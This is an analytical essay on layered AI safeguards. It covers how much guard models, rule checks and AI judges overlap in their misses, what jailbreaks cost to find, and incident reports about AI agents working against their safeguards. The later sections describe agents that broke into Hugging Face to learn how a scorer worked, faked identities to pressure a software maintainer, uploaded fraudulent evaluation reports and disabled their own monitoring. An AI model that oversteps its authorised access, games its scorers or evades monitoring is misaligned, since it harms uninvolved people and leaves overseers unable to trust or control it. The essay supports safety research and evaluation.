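The guard model's figure depended on the attack. A second automated attack, which made about a thirtieth as many tries, got past it 19% of the time. One of the text filters was even less consistent, blocking every prompt from an attack that adds garbled text and none from an attack that writes fluent sentences. A developer who took the filter's score from one study and the guard model's from another would therefore be combining results from different attacks.

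The stack was also unusable because it refused 83% of harmless requests, compared with 8% for the bare model and 26% for the guard model alone. It even refused some harmless requests that no single safeguard had refused. On Llama-2, none of 300 attacks got through the seven layers, but the layers also refused all 500 harmless requests. The bare model had already refused about four-fifths of those harmless requests. Plant staff would soon bypass a safety system that tripped this often. An AI developer would have to loosen the layers, and the measured miss rates would no longer apply.

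The results show that φ means little without a control. They are weak evidence about how much the layers around a leading commercial model overlap, because both models are tiny by 2026 standards and the attacks were single requests, not long conversations.

### Checks that work in different ways

Anthropic has measured how much the errors of its own safeguards overlap. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) uses about 7,000 exchanges in which human testers tried to get information related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Errors were more independent between a probe and a separate filter model than between two filter models. A probe combined with one small filter did better than a group of filters that used more compute.

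In this evaluation, Anthropic tested its own product on a fixed set of attacks. In the Vicuna experiment, one probe blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful requests, but none once the attacker had adapted to it. Anthropic's probes may be much better, but a fixed set of attacks can't show how well they would work against an attacker who adapts to them.

Yang found a similar pattern in checks on AI agents, which can run commands and change files as well as answer questions. A developer can check each action before the agent carries it out, using either fixed rules that look for dangerous patterns in the text or another AI model acting as a judge. Yang tested a layer of 174 rules and four AI judges on 1,119 actions, 560 of which a check should block.

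| Pair of checks | Each alone misses | Both, if independent | Both, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and one AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Yang converts such results into a number of independent layers:

number of layers = log(share that both miss) ÷ log(typical miss rate of one check)

The typical rate is the geometric mean of the two checks' miss rates. Together, the two judges in the table are worth about 1.3 layers, and the rules and a judge are worth about 2.1. All six pairs of judges overlapped significantly, but none of the four pairs that combined rules with a judge did.

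Choosing the second judge from another company helped little. A judge from OpenAI and one from DeepSeek were together equivalent to about 1.26 layers, no better than two judges from the same company.

For each of the four possible trios of judges, Yang counted how many dangerous actions each extra check caught that the trio had missed. The table adds up the results for all four trios. If a check refers an action to a human, the table counts that as a miss, because a developer may have nobody available to review it.

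| Check added to three judges | Misses alone | Extra actions caught, all trios |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 13.9% | 86 |
| Rules plus an extra set for cloud systems | 11.1% | 86 |
| A fourth judge | 13.3% on average | 22 |
| A crude list of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 9 |

On their own, the rules miss about as many actions as the fourth judge, but they caught almost four times as many of the actions that got past the trios. The extra cloud rules cut the rule layer's miss rate by a fifth but didn't improve the combined system, because every trio had already caught the actions they newly caught. A developer who chose checks by their separate scores would have added the cloud rules for no benefit.

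The advantage shrinks to 31 against 21 if a referral to a human counts as a catch. One judge referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. Comparing published results therefore requires knowing how the researchers counted referrals.

The rules also have to cover the kinds of actions being checked. They missed 53% of the dangerous actions in a set that mostly involved cloud systems and software supply chains. Every check missed most of the dangerous commands in a set from another research team, and when rules were paired with a judge, their misses were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence.

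Yang planned to accept that rules and judges are independent only if the data could rule out anything more than a modest association. No pair passed, and Yang doesn't claim to have shown independence. Three of the four pairs had too few joint misses to pass even if the checks were perfectly independent. The study also didn't include anyone trying to evade the checks, and someone who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them.

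### Alignment techniques

Filters and judges try to stop harmful requests, answers and actions. Alignment techniques try to give a model the aims its developers intended, and some developers hope that several techniques will cover for one another. Dung and Mai compared seven of them against seven conditions in which a technique might fail:

- Safety costs so much, in money or performance, that developers won't pay for it.
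- AI abilities grow to extreme levels or in sudden jumps.
- A model learns early in training to pretend to be aligned.
- AI systems collude with one another.
- Training on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave broadly.
- Judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- A model behaves well in training and dangerously in new situations.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions in which it may fail |
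|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | People rate answers, and training favours the kind they prefer | 5 |
| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | An AI rates the answers, following written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 |
| Debate | Two AIs argue and a human picks the winner | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Developers find and alter internal patterns linked to traits such as dishonesty | 2 |
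| Scientist AI | The system explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals | 1, and 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | People split hard tasks into easier ones for AIs, then train a stronger AI on the results | 2 |

The first three techniques fit easily into the way companies already train models. All three share five of the seven conditions, and two of them share a sixth. Using all three may therefore add little protection against, for example, a model that pretends to be aligned. Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid most of the conditions, but Dung and Mai think they would reduce performance so much, or require so much labour, that companies are unlikely to adopt them without help. Dung and Mai see more promise in combining debate with representation engineering, which share only one condition, dangerous behaviour in new situations.

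The two researchers filled in these entries by judgement, and they call the analysis exploratory. Some entries are shaky. For example, they mark iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion in their table, but write in the text that it may be prone to both. Counting shared conditions doesn't give the probability that two techniques fail together, since they could share a condition that almost never arises. The comparison is more useful as a list of overlaps to test than as an estimate of risk.

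It also leaves out monitoring and safety testing, which Dung and Mai consider promising because they differ so much from the seven techniques. Yang's result for rules and judges offers some support for that idea, although rules for an agent's actions differ greatly from techniques for shaping a model's aims.

### Overlaps that an opponent creates

A commenter on LessWrong, where Foom had shared its article about the paper, made the more basic objection that studying correlated failures "doesn't matter when you have an intelligent adversary", because the adversary can make failures coincide that normally would not. The article's author accepted the criticism.

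Some evidence supports the objection. On a test system built from open models, McKenzie and colleagues found that attacking the layers in stages succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 0% for conventional attacks. Their filters were probably much smaller than commercial ones, but they were also set to raise more false alarms than a real product could tolerate.

The objection also applies to Dung and Mai's favoured pair. In their table, deception defeats representation engineering but not debate, and collusion defeats debate but not representation engineering. The two techniques look complementary if deception and collusion occur separately, but a single AI system that could both deceive its developers and collude with the other debater might defeat both techniques at once.

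The overlap measured without an opponent still matters. An opponent has to find or create an overlap before using it, and that is easier when the layers already miss many of the same things, as in the earlier example of two layers that were weak on the same inputs. Such a measurement is therefore better evidence that layers will fail together than that they won't. Yang's figures are a good reason not to rely on a second AI judge, since the two judges miss many of the same actions before anyone tries to fool them. They are a weaker reason to trust the rules and a judge together, because an opponent may be able to write an action that gets past both.

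## Measuring AI safeguards by the effort needed to break them

Someone who wants dangerous help from an AI model can keep trying until an attempt gets past every layer. A developer can't promise that no attempt will ever succeed, but it can measure how much work success takes, much as a safe's rating gives how many minutes its door can withstand a break-in. A *jailbreak* is any method that gets a model to give help it should refuse. Most published tests report only the share of jailbreak attempts that succeed.

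### What a success rate leaves out

An attack success rate means little without the number of attempts, because a tester could accurately report very different rates for the same model. If each attempt has a 1% chance of working, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works is about 10% after ten attempts, 63% after 100 and 99% after 500.

A test with a fixed number of tries can also hide differences in how much effort it takes to break each model. *Compute-Aware Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Language Models* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which two models are asked for a defamatory article. One writes it at once, and the other writes it only on the tenth request. A test that allows ten tries scores both as failing 100% of the time, although the second took ten times as much effort to break.

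The kind of attack matters too. In the benchmark *aiXamine* (2026), the model Grok 4.1 scored 99 out of 100 for resisting one set of attacks and 38 against an attack that adapts to the model's replies. Cisco, the network equipment company, tested 15 commercial models with single requests and with conversations in which the attacker could keep pressing. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) gives these success rates:

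| Model | Single requests | Longer conversations |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.4 | Low single digits | Nearly 25% |
| Google's Gemini 3 Pro | About 18% | 73% |
| Anthropic's Claude models | Low single digits | 11% to 16% |
| Amazon's Nova 2 Lite | Relatively high | About 8% |

The two tests rank the models differently, so a buyer who saw only the first column could choose the wrong model. The last row is odd, because an attacker who may continue a conversation can't do worse than one who must stop after the first message. The two tests probably used different attacks as well as different numbers of messages.

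Ehghaghi and colleagues cite research in which attackers adapted their methods to each of 12 recent defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time. The defences' developers had reported almost no successful attacks.

### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer most harmful requests in a field. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) explained that his team at the Institute concentrates on universal jailbreaks because an attacker needs a method that keeps working over the many exchanges a harmful project takes.

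| What the Institute compared | Faster to break | Slower to break |
|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart (biological misuse) | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| One model, on different kinds of request | 10 minutes (other harms) | About 5 hours (biological misuse) |
| Recent models from different companies | 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

The first comparison, about 40-fold, appears in the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The ten-minute attack used a method that was already public, while the seven-hour attack required the expert to invent a new one. Once found, both worked about equally well. By the time of the report, the Institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, and the jailbroken answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

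Companies' investment in safeguards explains the improvement better than the models' growing ability does. In data from a public competition, models' scores on a standard test of scientific knowledge accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well they resisted attack. The companies that made progress had added filters and monitoring and searched for jailbreaks to fix. They did this mostly in biology, which is why the same model can take five hours to break on one subject and ten minutes on another.

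Davies called time "a pretty rough metric". It depends partly on who is attacking, and the Institute expects a novice to take far longer than its own staff. It also depends on luck. Suppose an expert is equally likely to succeed in any hour of searching. One search that took seven hours would then be consistent with a true average of anywhere from about two hours to more than 270. If each of the Institute's first two figures came from a single search, two equally strong safeguards would show a 40-fold gap or wider, in either direction, about one time in 20. The improvement is probably real, but "40 times" is a rough estimate of its size.

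Attackers improve as well. Davies said his own team had developed more sophisticated methods each time defenders made progress, so hours of expert work in 2025 and 2026 are not directly comparable. The most recent estimate comes from Adam Gleave, who runs the American research nonprofit FAR.AI. According to Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, the notes to a podcast interview, he thinks a determined expert would need weeks to break the best-defended models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but a few hours at most to break open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

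### The price of a jailbreak

In July 2026 FAR.AI published *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a ranking that measures effort in dollars. It tested four commercial models in the same way: Grok 4.5 from SpaceXAI, Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google DeepMind, Claude Fable 5 from Anthropic and GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI.

They collected 67 known techniques, mostly from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced attacker on their team chose another 500. The harmful requests covered five fields: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive, and cyber attacks. Each field had 72 requests, half of them technical questions that outside experts had reviewed.

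Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so they tested in three stages. Each combination first faced eight requests in a field. If it worked on at least half, it faced 24 others, and if it worked on at least half of those, it faced all 72. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak for that field if it worked on at least 54 of the 72 (75%). An answer counted as a success only if it complied with the request, stayed on the subject and contained enough of the harmful details on a checklist.

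| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above an estimated $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above an estimated $14,000 |

The expert's choices worked 77% of the time on Grok and 46% on Gemini, compared with 6.3% and 1.8% for random choices. The prices in the last column are for an attacker who chooses at random, so a skilled attacker would probably pay much less.

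Automated graders judged the answers. Timm and colleagues checked the graders against 600 examples that people had labelled. The graders missed 24% of the answers that people counted as successful jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2% of the rest, so the counts in the table are more likely too low than too high.

The dollar figures depend heavily on assumptions about how the attacker searches. The $58 is an average, the total spent on random search divided by the number of jailbreaks found. An attacker who needs only one must also make sure that it works reliably. For cyber attacks on Grok, FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives a cost of $24. For the same safeguard, Timm and colleagues estimate $206 for an attacker who needs a single reliable jailbreak, or $954 if the attacker doesn't discard weak candidates early. The highest of these prices is about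 40 times the lowest. The order of the models stayed the same under every set of assumptions that Timm and colleagues tried, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the individual prices.

The announcement also says that $58 bought an attack that worked in every field tested. The full results don't support this, because neither search found a universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5. The count included any jailbreak that was universal in at least one field.

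Rohin Shah, who directs safety and alignment research at Google DeepMind, replied that the results "should not be interpreted as a comprehensive assessment" of Gemini's safety and security, because some jailbreaks are more severe than others. He is right that the leaderboard doesn't measure severity. Timm and colleagues checked whether answers were specific and on topic, but not whether they were correct or would help anyone cause harm. Earlier research found that a jailbroken model can give much worse answers, though newer work suggests this effect fades as models become more capable. But Shah's point doesn't explain the difference between the companies, since all four models faced the same requests. Timm and colleagues based their minimum standard on defences that other developers already use, and meeting it doesn't show that a model is secure.

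### Why $14,000 is only a lower bound

The $14,000 cost of breaking Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is a statistical estimate from a random search of 1,000 combinations that found no universal jailbreaks. If three or more in every 1,000 combinations were universal jailbreaks, such a search would have found at least one about 95% of the time, so the true rate is probably below three in 1,000. At exactly three in 1,000, an attacker would have to try 333 combinations on average, which Timm and colleagues estimate would cost about $14,200, or $43 each.

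They describe this as the least an attacker would probably have to spend, but their formula gives an average. If the rate were exactly three in 1,000, about one attacker in four would succeed within the first 100 tries, which would cost roughly $4,300.

The figure is also the same for every model and field where the search found nothing, including biology on Grok and Gemini. It therefore depends more on how many combinations FAR.AI tried than on how strong any one safeguard is. If a search ten times as large had also found nothing, the bound would have risen to about $142,000 with no change to the models. The true cost may be far higher, or no such jailbreak may exist among the combinations.

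Other attackers could succeed with less effort. Timm and colleagues deliberately left out adaptive attacks, which use each reply to improve the next attempt and which they consider especially effective against the best-defended models. The Institute's experts, who can adapt their attacks, have broken the biology safeguards of every system they tested. On the other hand, someone without FAR.AI's software would have to build something similar or work by hand.

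Later results support the same conclusion. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* covers 17 benchmarks that the AI safety company Gray Swan runs on newer models, and reports that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure. Google's newest models did best on one of the benchmarks, following instructions hidden in the material they were reading only about 2% of the time within 15 attacks. That benchmark tests a different weakness from the one FAR.AI tested, so the result doesn't show that Google has closed the earlier gap.

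### Counting computation

API prices change and experts differ, so Ehghaghi and colleagues propose counting the arithmetic operations an attack uses, a measure close to a cryptographer's work factor. They add up the computation of the model under attack, of any second model that writes the attempts, and of the model that judges whether they worked. Handling one message takes roughly

operations ≈ 2 × number of parameters × length in tokens

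where parameters are the numbers a model learns in training and tokens are the word fragments it reads and writes. Plotting the share of harmful requests that an attack has got answered against the average computation spent gives a curve for each model. One useful summary is the computation at which that share reaches 50%.

They tried this on ten small open-weight models with three kinds of automated attack. Within one model, the computation needed to get harmful answers varied up to fivefold between categories of harm. Extra safety training raised the computation needed overall, but some categories still took little. Larger models were harder to break with the attack that used the most computation, but size made little difference to an attack that reuses standard templates and needs little computation. An attacker could also save computation by preparing an attack on one model and using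 it on another.

The method puts very different attacks on one scale, and the result doesn't depend on the attacker's hardware. But the formula needs the number of parameters, which companies often keep secret for their leading models, so outsiders usually can't apply it to those models.

Measuring effort by computation also leaves out human ideas. The Institute's ten-minute attack needed very little computation because it used a method someone else had published. Small models also use very little computation. A model with eight billion parameters uses about five trillion operations on a 300-token reply, so a chip that does a thousand trillion operations a second could, at full speed, produce 1,000 such replies in about five seconds. Doubling that time would deter nobody, but doubling the hours of expert work an attack requires might.

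### From effort to risk

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For misuse safeguards, the argument must connect the measured effort needed to break them to an expected amount of harm. This requires estimating how many people would try, how much effort each could put in, and how much the model's help would add to their chance of success. Timm and colleagues don't attempt this, saying that a full safety case needs detailed risk modelling and that a minimum standard is much easier to set.

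Suppose 1,000 people who would misuse a model have $500 each, 50 have $20,000 each and two have $1 million each. People with more money can do more with the same advice, so suppose too that the model's help would add one in 10,000 to each person's yearly chance of carrying out a serious attack in the first group, one in 1,000 in the second and one in 100 in the third.

| Cost of a universal jailbreak | People who can afford it | Extra attacks expected per year |
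|---|---|---|
| $278 | 1,052 | 0.17 |
| $14,000 | 52 | 0.07 |
| $25,000 | 2 | 0.02 |
| Any cost, once somebody publishes the method | 1,052 | 0.17 |

Raising the cost from $278 to $14,000 shuts out 95% of these people but removes only 59% of the added risk, because the people who remain are more dangerous. An increase also reduces risk only if someone can no longer afford to break the safeguards. Going from $278 to $501 excludes 1,000 people, but a further increase to $19,999 excludes nobody else. A developer's report that its safeguards are now ten times as hard to break therefore doesn't by itself show whether risk has fallen.

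The numbers of people and their chances of success are guesses, and estimating them raises the difficulty that the Department of Homeland Security met when it tried to assign probabilities to terrorists' decisions. But testers can measure the effort needed to break the safeguards, which is an advantage of the safety case. A developer can also ask how many capable people there would have to be for the risk to become unacceptable.

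The last row shows the main weakness of any effort figure. A jailbreak costs a lot to find but almost nothing to copy, so the cost of finding one deters only people who have to find their own. Someone who spends $14,000 can recover the money by selling the method to 28 of the people with $500, at $500 each. A work factor in cryptography holds up better, because an attacker who recovers one key by trying every possibility has to start again for the next.

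Attackers can also choose a different model. If Claude Fable 5 costs more than $14,000 to break and Grok 4.5 costs $58, all 1,052 people can get whatever help Grok can give. Strong safeguards on one model then reduce only the risk from abilities that easier-to-break models lack. Biology is a partial exception, since FAR.AI's random search found no universal jailbreak for it on any of the four models. Gleave attributes this to every company having begun with biology, and to the line between harmless and dangerous questions being clearer there than in chemistry.

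Open-weight models limit how long this protection can last. The UK AI Security Institute argues that safeguards on the leading models can only delay misuse, because a given ability gets cheaper to build every year and eventually appears in models without safeguards. It estimated that open models were four to eight months behind the leading ones. In that time, governments can prepare and defenders can use the new abilities first.

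### Bans, repairs and disclosure

The effort figures above mostly leave out what a company does after it notices an attack. The company can close the attacker's account, but this does little to deter attacks if a new account is cheap. Gleave notes that Anthropic has blocked customers in China, yet everyone he knows there has a Claude account, because resellers provide them. He suggests requiring a minimum deposit, which would raise the cost of replacing accounts without making customers prove who they are.

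Suppose that finding a jailbreak takes 2,000 harmful requests, and that the company closes an account after an average of 100. The attacker needs about 20 accounts, which add $100 to the cost at $5 each. If each account instead requires a $500 deposit that is lost in a ban, they add $10,000. Somebody with only $500 could open one account and would usually lose it long before finding a jailbreak. The deposit would not hinder a person who buys a finished method, or who practises on another company's model and switches only when the attack works.

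Repair speed determines how long a jailbreak is useful. If attackers always start a new search as soon as the company repairs the last jailbreak, then

share of time the model is open = repair time ÷ (search time + repair time)

If attackers need two weeks to find each jailbreak, a company that repairs each one in a day leaves the model open 7% of the time. The share rises to 33% if repairs take a week and 68% if they take 30 days. Faster repair can therefore protect as much as a stronger safeguard. It helps especially against projects that need weeks of advice, since the attacker would have to find several jailbreaks to finish the project. These figures don't hold if attackers find several jailbreaks in advance and keep the spares secret. Gleave's interview notes compare jailbreaks to unpatched software flaws, which are valuable to whoever holds them.

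A company can't fix a jailbreak it doesn't know about. Some companies pay outsiders for reports, and the Institute reports what it finds to developers and works with them on fixes. FAR.AI gave the companies its full results before publication and left operational details out of the public version. Jailbreaks are easier to fix than flaws in plant controllers, because a company that runs its own model can update it for every customer at once. But a company can't recall an open-weight model, so a published jailbreak works on existing copies for as long as people keep them.

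Developers disagree about which reports are urgent. Gleave says one company will treat a universal jailbreak as a top-priority emergency, while another will say that fixing a similar finding is "not on our roadmap".

Governments can also react strongly to a much smaller finding. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, according to the security company F5 (2026). Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify a few known software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it had to shut both models down for everyone. The company objected that the jailbreak was narrow and not universal.

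About a month later, FAR.AI's 1,500 combinations produced no universal jailbreak for cyber attacks on Fable 5. The two findings are compatible, because a model can fail on a few requests and still resist any method that works across a field. Gleave's notes list a common severity scale among the things developers could share. A scale that recorded how many requests a jailbreak unlocks and how much effort it took to find would distinguish the Amazon finding from the hundreds of universal jailbreaks in Grok. It would still need a judgement about harm, since one correct answer to a dangerous question could do more harm than 54 vague ones.

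## When the AI system itself may be working against its safeguards

A jailbreak needs a person who wants harmful help. But companies also run AI models as agents, which can work towards a goal for hours or days. In the summer of 2026, some of these agents broke into computers that nobody had told them to touch. If an agent is misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its developers did not intend, the hazard is the AI system itself, and it starts out inside the barriers. Unlike petrol, it can read about its safeguards, test them and use the results.

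### One system meets every layer

Someone who sends a chatbot a harmful request usually sees only the refusal. An agent that works for days encounters its access limits, its network restrictions and the software that grades its work, and it can apply what it learns from one to the others. It can often test these barriers separately, like the opponent who needed about 300 tries instead of a million to get past three barriers.

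Some layers may themselves be AI models, such as those developers use to grade agents' work. A grader built from the same model as the agent will probably share its blind spots. Dung and Mai's condition for stacking alignment techniques, that they must fail in different circumstances, applies to graders too. In June 2026, a government website blocked an OpenAI agent, which kept trying until it had downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data without permission. The model that checked its work marked some answers right and others wrong, but didn't consistently flag the unauthorised access. This account is from Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*, a Romanian article that draws on Fortune's reporting. On 6 October another OpenAI grader, itself meant as a safeguard, tried to upload fraudulent reports about an evaluation's results.

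### What copies can share

A company can run thousands of copies of one agent at once. Suppose an agent needs three separate discoveries to get out of a test environment and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making each one. If 1,200 agents work alone, the chance that any one of them makes all three is about 1 in 800,000. If they share what they find, the chance that at least one agent makes a given discovery is 70%, and the chance that the group makes all three, which every agent can then use, is about one in three.

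Keeping agents apart is therefore itself a safeguard, and it failed at OpenAI in July 2026. The most detailed outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI for METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

On 7 July OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity exercises. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but they all downloaded software from one internal server that did not keep its users apart. On 8 July some agents found that they could leave messages there. The shared server undermined the separation between test environments, as a shared inlet valve undermines the independence of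 a tank's alarm and gas detector.

Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 10 July an agent had found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, and the next morning another discovery let the agents read files on the company's servers. Hundreds of agents dropped other work to join the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part.

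About 95% of the attackers ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, with its filters against cyber misuse switched off for the exercise. Being copies seems to have helped the agents coordinate. They often understood messages that looked too cryptic to follow. METR thinks this may be because they shared so much background. Two agents also invented the personal mailbox separately, about five hours apart.

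OpenAI had already had a warning. On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights over the same internal service and left messages for one another there. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI investigated, dealt with the flaw behind the administrator rights, and switched to a fresh copy of the service, erasing the messages. New agents were exchanging messages within a day of the restart, because the repair had closed one route but had not separated the agents.

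### A safeguard that did not exist

METR infers from the agents' written reasoning (the text a model produces while working out an answer) that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the exercise's automatic scorer worked, and less to steal answers.

ExploitGym's developers estimate that they unintentionally made 30% to 40% of its targets impossible to exploit through the specified flaw. Agents given these targets soon worked out how to produce the correct flag without exploiting the target. But they concluded from the developers' published paper that the scorer would also read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained this way. As far as METR knows, OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flag. Instead, they spent days looking for ways to fool the check they expected, which led to the break-in.

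In LOPA, a safeguard can only reduce the number of demands that reach the next one, so LOPA cannot represent this case, where the mere idea of a second check led the hazard to do more damage.

METR used AI models to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The models found interest in the scorer in 97 cases, interest in solutions or other agents' records in 89, and a wish to help other agents in 21. The researchers did not have time to check these classifications closely. Some agents also ran experiments that would probably ruin their own task so that others could learn from the result. Penalizing one agent is a weak deterrent if that agent will accept the penalty to help the group.

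The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One noted, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." At least one refused to take part, and another avoided deleting or rebooting Hugging Face's machines, but these doubts rarely changed what the agents did.

These findings have limits. The records were too long for three people to read, so the researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They found it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose record it was reading. They didn't notice it lying but couldn't rule that out. A chemical plant would not count such an inspector as independent either, because it shares a component with the hazard. The 1,200 agents were also a small minority of those that OpenAI launched, and METR's percentages describe only agents that found the board.

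### Tests that a system can recognise

Plant staff carry out a proof test on a shut-off valve by closing it on purpose, perhaps once a year. A hidden fault can develop at any time between tests, so

average probability of failure on demand ≈ fault rate × time between tests ÷ 2

If a valve develops disabling faults at a rate of 0.02 a year and staff test it yearly, its probability of failing when needed is 0.01, the same as for the petrol tank's shut-off system. If nobody tests it for ten years, the probability is about 0.1. The formula assumes that the valve behaves the same way in a test as it would during an overflow. A valve that closes on an idle line may still stick against full flow, but it can't detect a test and change its behaviour in response.

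An AI model sometimes treats its situation as a test, which is called evaluation awareness. In a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% over one training run. Researchers can see it in a model's written reasoning only when the model mentions it explicitly, so such figures may be too low.

How much this matters depends on which tests the model recognises. Suppose it never misbehaves in 1,000 tests. If it would have acted the same way outside testing, its true rate of misbehaviour in such situations is probably below 0.3%. If it behaved well in a random 206 of the tests because it recognised them, the other 794 still support an upper limit of about 0.4%. But suppose only 20 of the tests offered a real temptation, and the model recognised those 20. The 1,000 tests then provide no evidence about what it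 does when tempted. This case is more worrying because an extreme situation is more likely to look staged.

A model can make the opposite mistake and treat real people as part of an exercise. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is still trying to work out whether that happened in its own tests.

### Ten runs out of 122

On 28 July 2026 AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers from a cyber evaluation in which agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. According to AISI's August *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of 122 runs had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. In the worst case, an agent invented several identities to pressure the volunteer maintainer of a public software project into accepting malicious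 code. The volunteer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

The 43 runs were not separate trials, so the nine failures among them don't establish a failure rate of about 21% for Mythos 5. One agent left accounts and instructions in public, which later agents found and used, and most of the 19 actions belonged to a single line of activity. Engineers can count valve failures as separate events because valves don't learn from one another, but testers can't count these failures that way.

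The conditions were also unusually permissive. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, switched off the developers' filters and not told the agents to leave real people alone. Without those layers, stopping the agents' worst attempts depended on human vigilance, which AISI says sometimes succeeded only narrowly.

AISI calls its evidence on whether the agents thought the situation was fictional "a mixed picture". Anthropic's own review, published on 23 October, found that Mythos 5 was very hard to turn away from the attack, even after the company told the model that it was dealing with real developers, according to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety Since the Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). That weakens the explanation that the model thought the situation was fictional, although a model can doubt what it is told. Anthropic says its newer models are less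 likely to behave this way.

More cases emerged that month, and OpenAI's public list had reached 19 incidents, the latest from 6 October. Four of the newest entries dated from June, and OpenAI rated two of them critical. The rating describes severity and does not explain why the agents acted as they did. OpenAI has also told more than 100 organisations that its models may have affected their systems, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*. NDTV's *OpenAI Says 2 Of Its AI Agents Disabled Their Own Safety Monitors* reports that two coding agents disabled or removed monitoring tools in October, and that OpenAI could not yet tell whether they had followed instructions too literally or tended to evade monitoring.

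### Plan, score-seeking or confusion

None of these cases shows a system with a hidden long-term aim. One of the Hugging Face investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot". A reader replied that the system may simply be trying very hard to finish its task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator may become useful ways to do that.

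Training could produce this habit without anyone intending it. According to Financiarul, Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, has hypothesised that OpenAI's scoring programs had earlier rewarded cheating they failed to detect, which made agents more likely to cheat again. The Decoder reports that METR wants inquiries into such incidents to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, but that question was outside the scope of the Hugging Face investigation.

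If agents misbehave only to get the score, developers can remove much of the reason to by setting tasks that have a solution, as a stronger heater would have done at Bayer's plant. The evidence for this is mixed. Some of AISI's tasks wrongly implied that there was no legitimate solution, which may have pushed agents further. But agents also overstepped in runs where they had everything they needed. In another of OpenAI's June cases, an agent kept developing a forbidden route to the internet after finding another way to answer, and even after finishing the task.

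In other failures, the model hardly seems to be pursuing a goal. In July, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police site, which marked the tip as spam.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of models' error is erratic in this way. They gave models the same task at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

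error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is the scatter of its answers around that average. A model that always picks the same wrong option has only bias, while one that picks a different option each time has a lot of variance.

Hägele and colleagues tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic and the open Qwen3 family on science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that was erratic. As Qwen3 models got bigger, their errors became less erratic on easy questions and more erratic on the hardest ones, though this last trend was noisy. The researchers, several of whom work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

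Their models date from 2025, and they believe their tasks rewarded what people actually wanted. When training rewards the wrong thing, they expect systematic error to dominate as models improve, and Bengio's hypothesis describes such a case. Even if a large share of the error is erratic, the small systematic remainder could still cause most of the harm.

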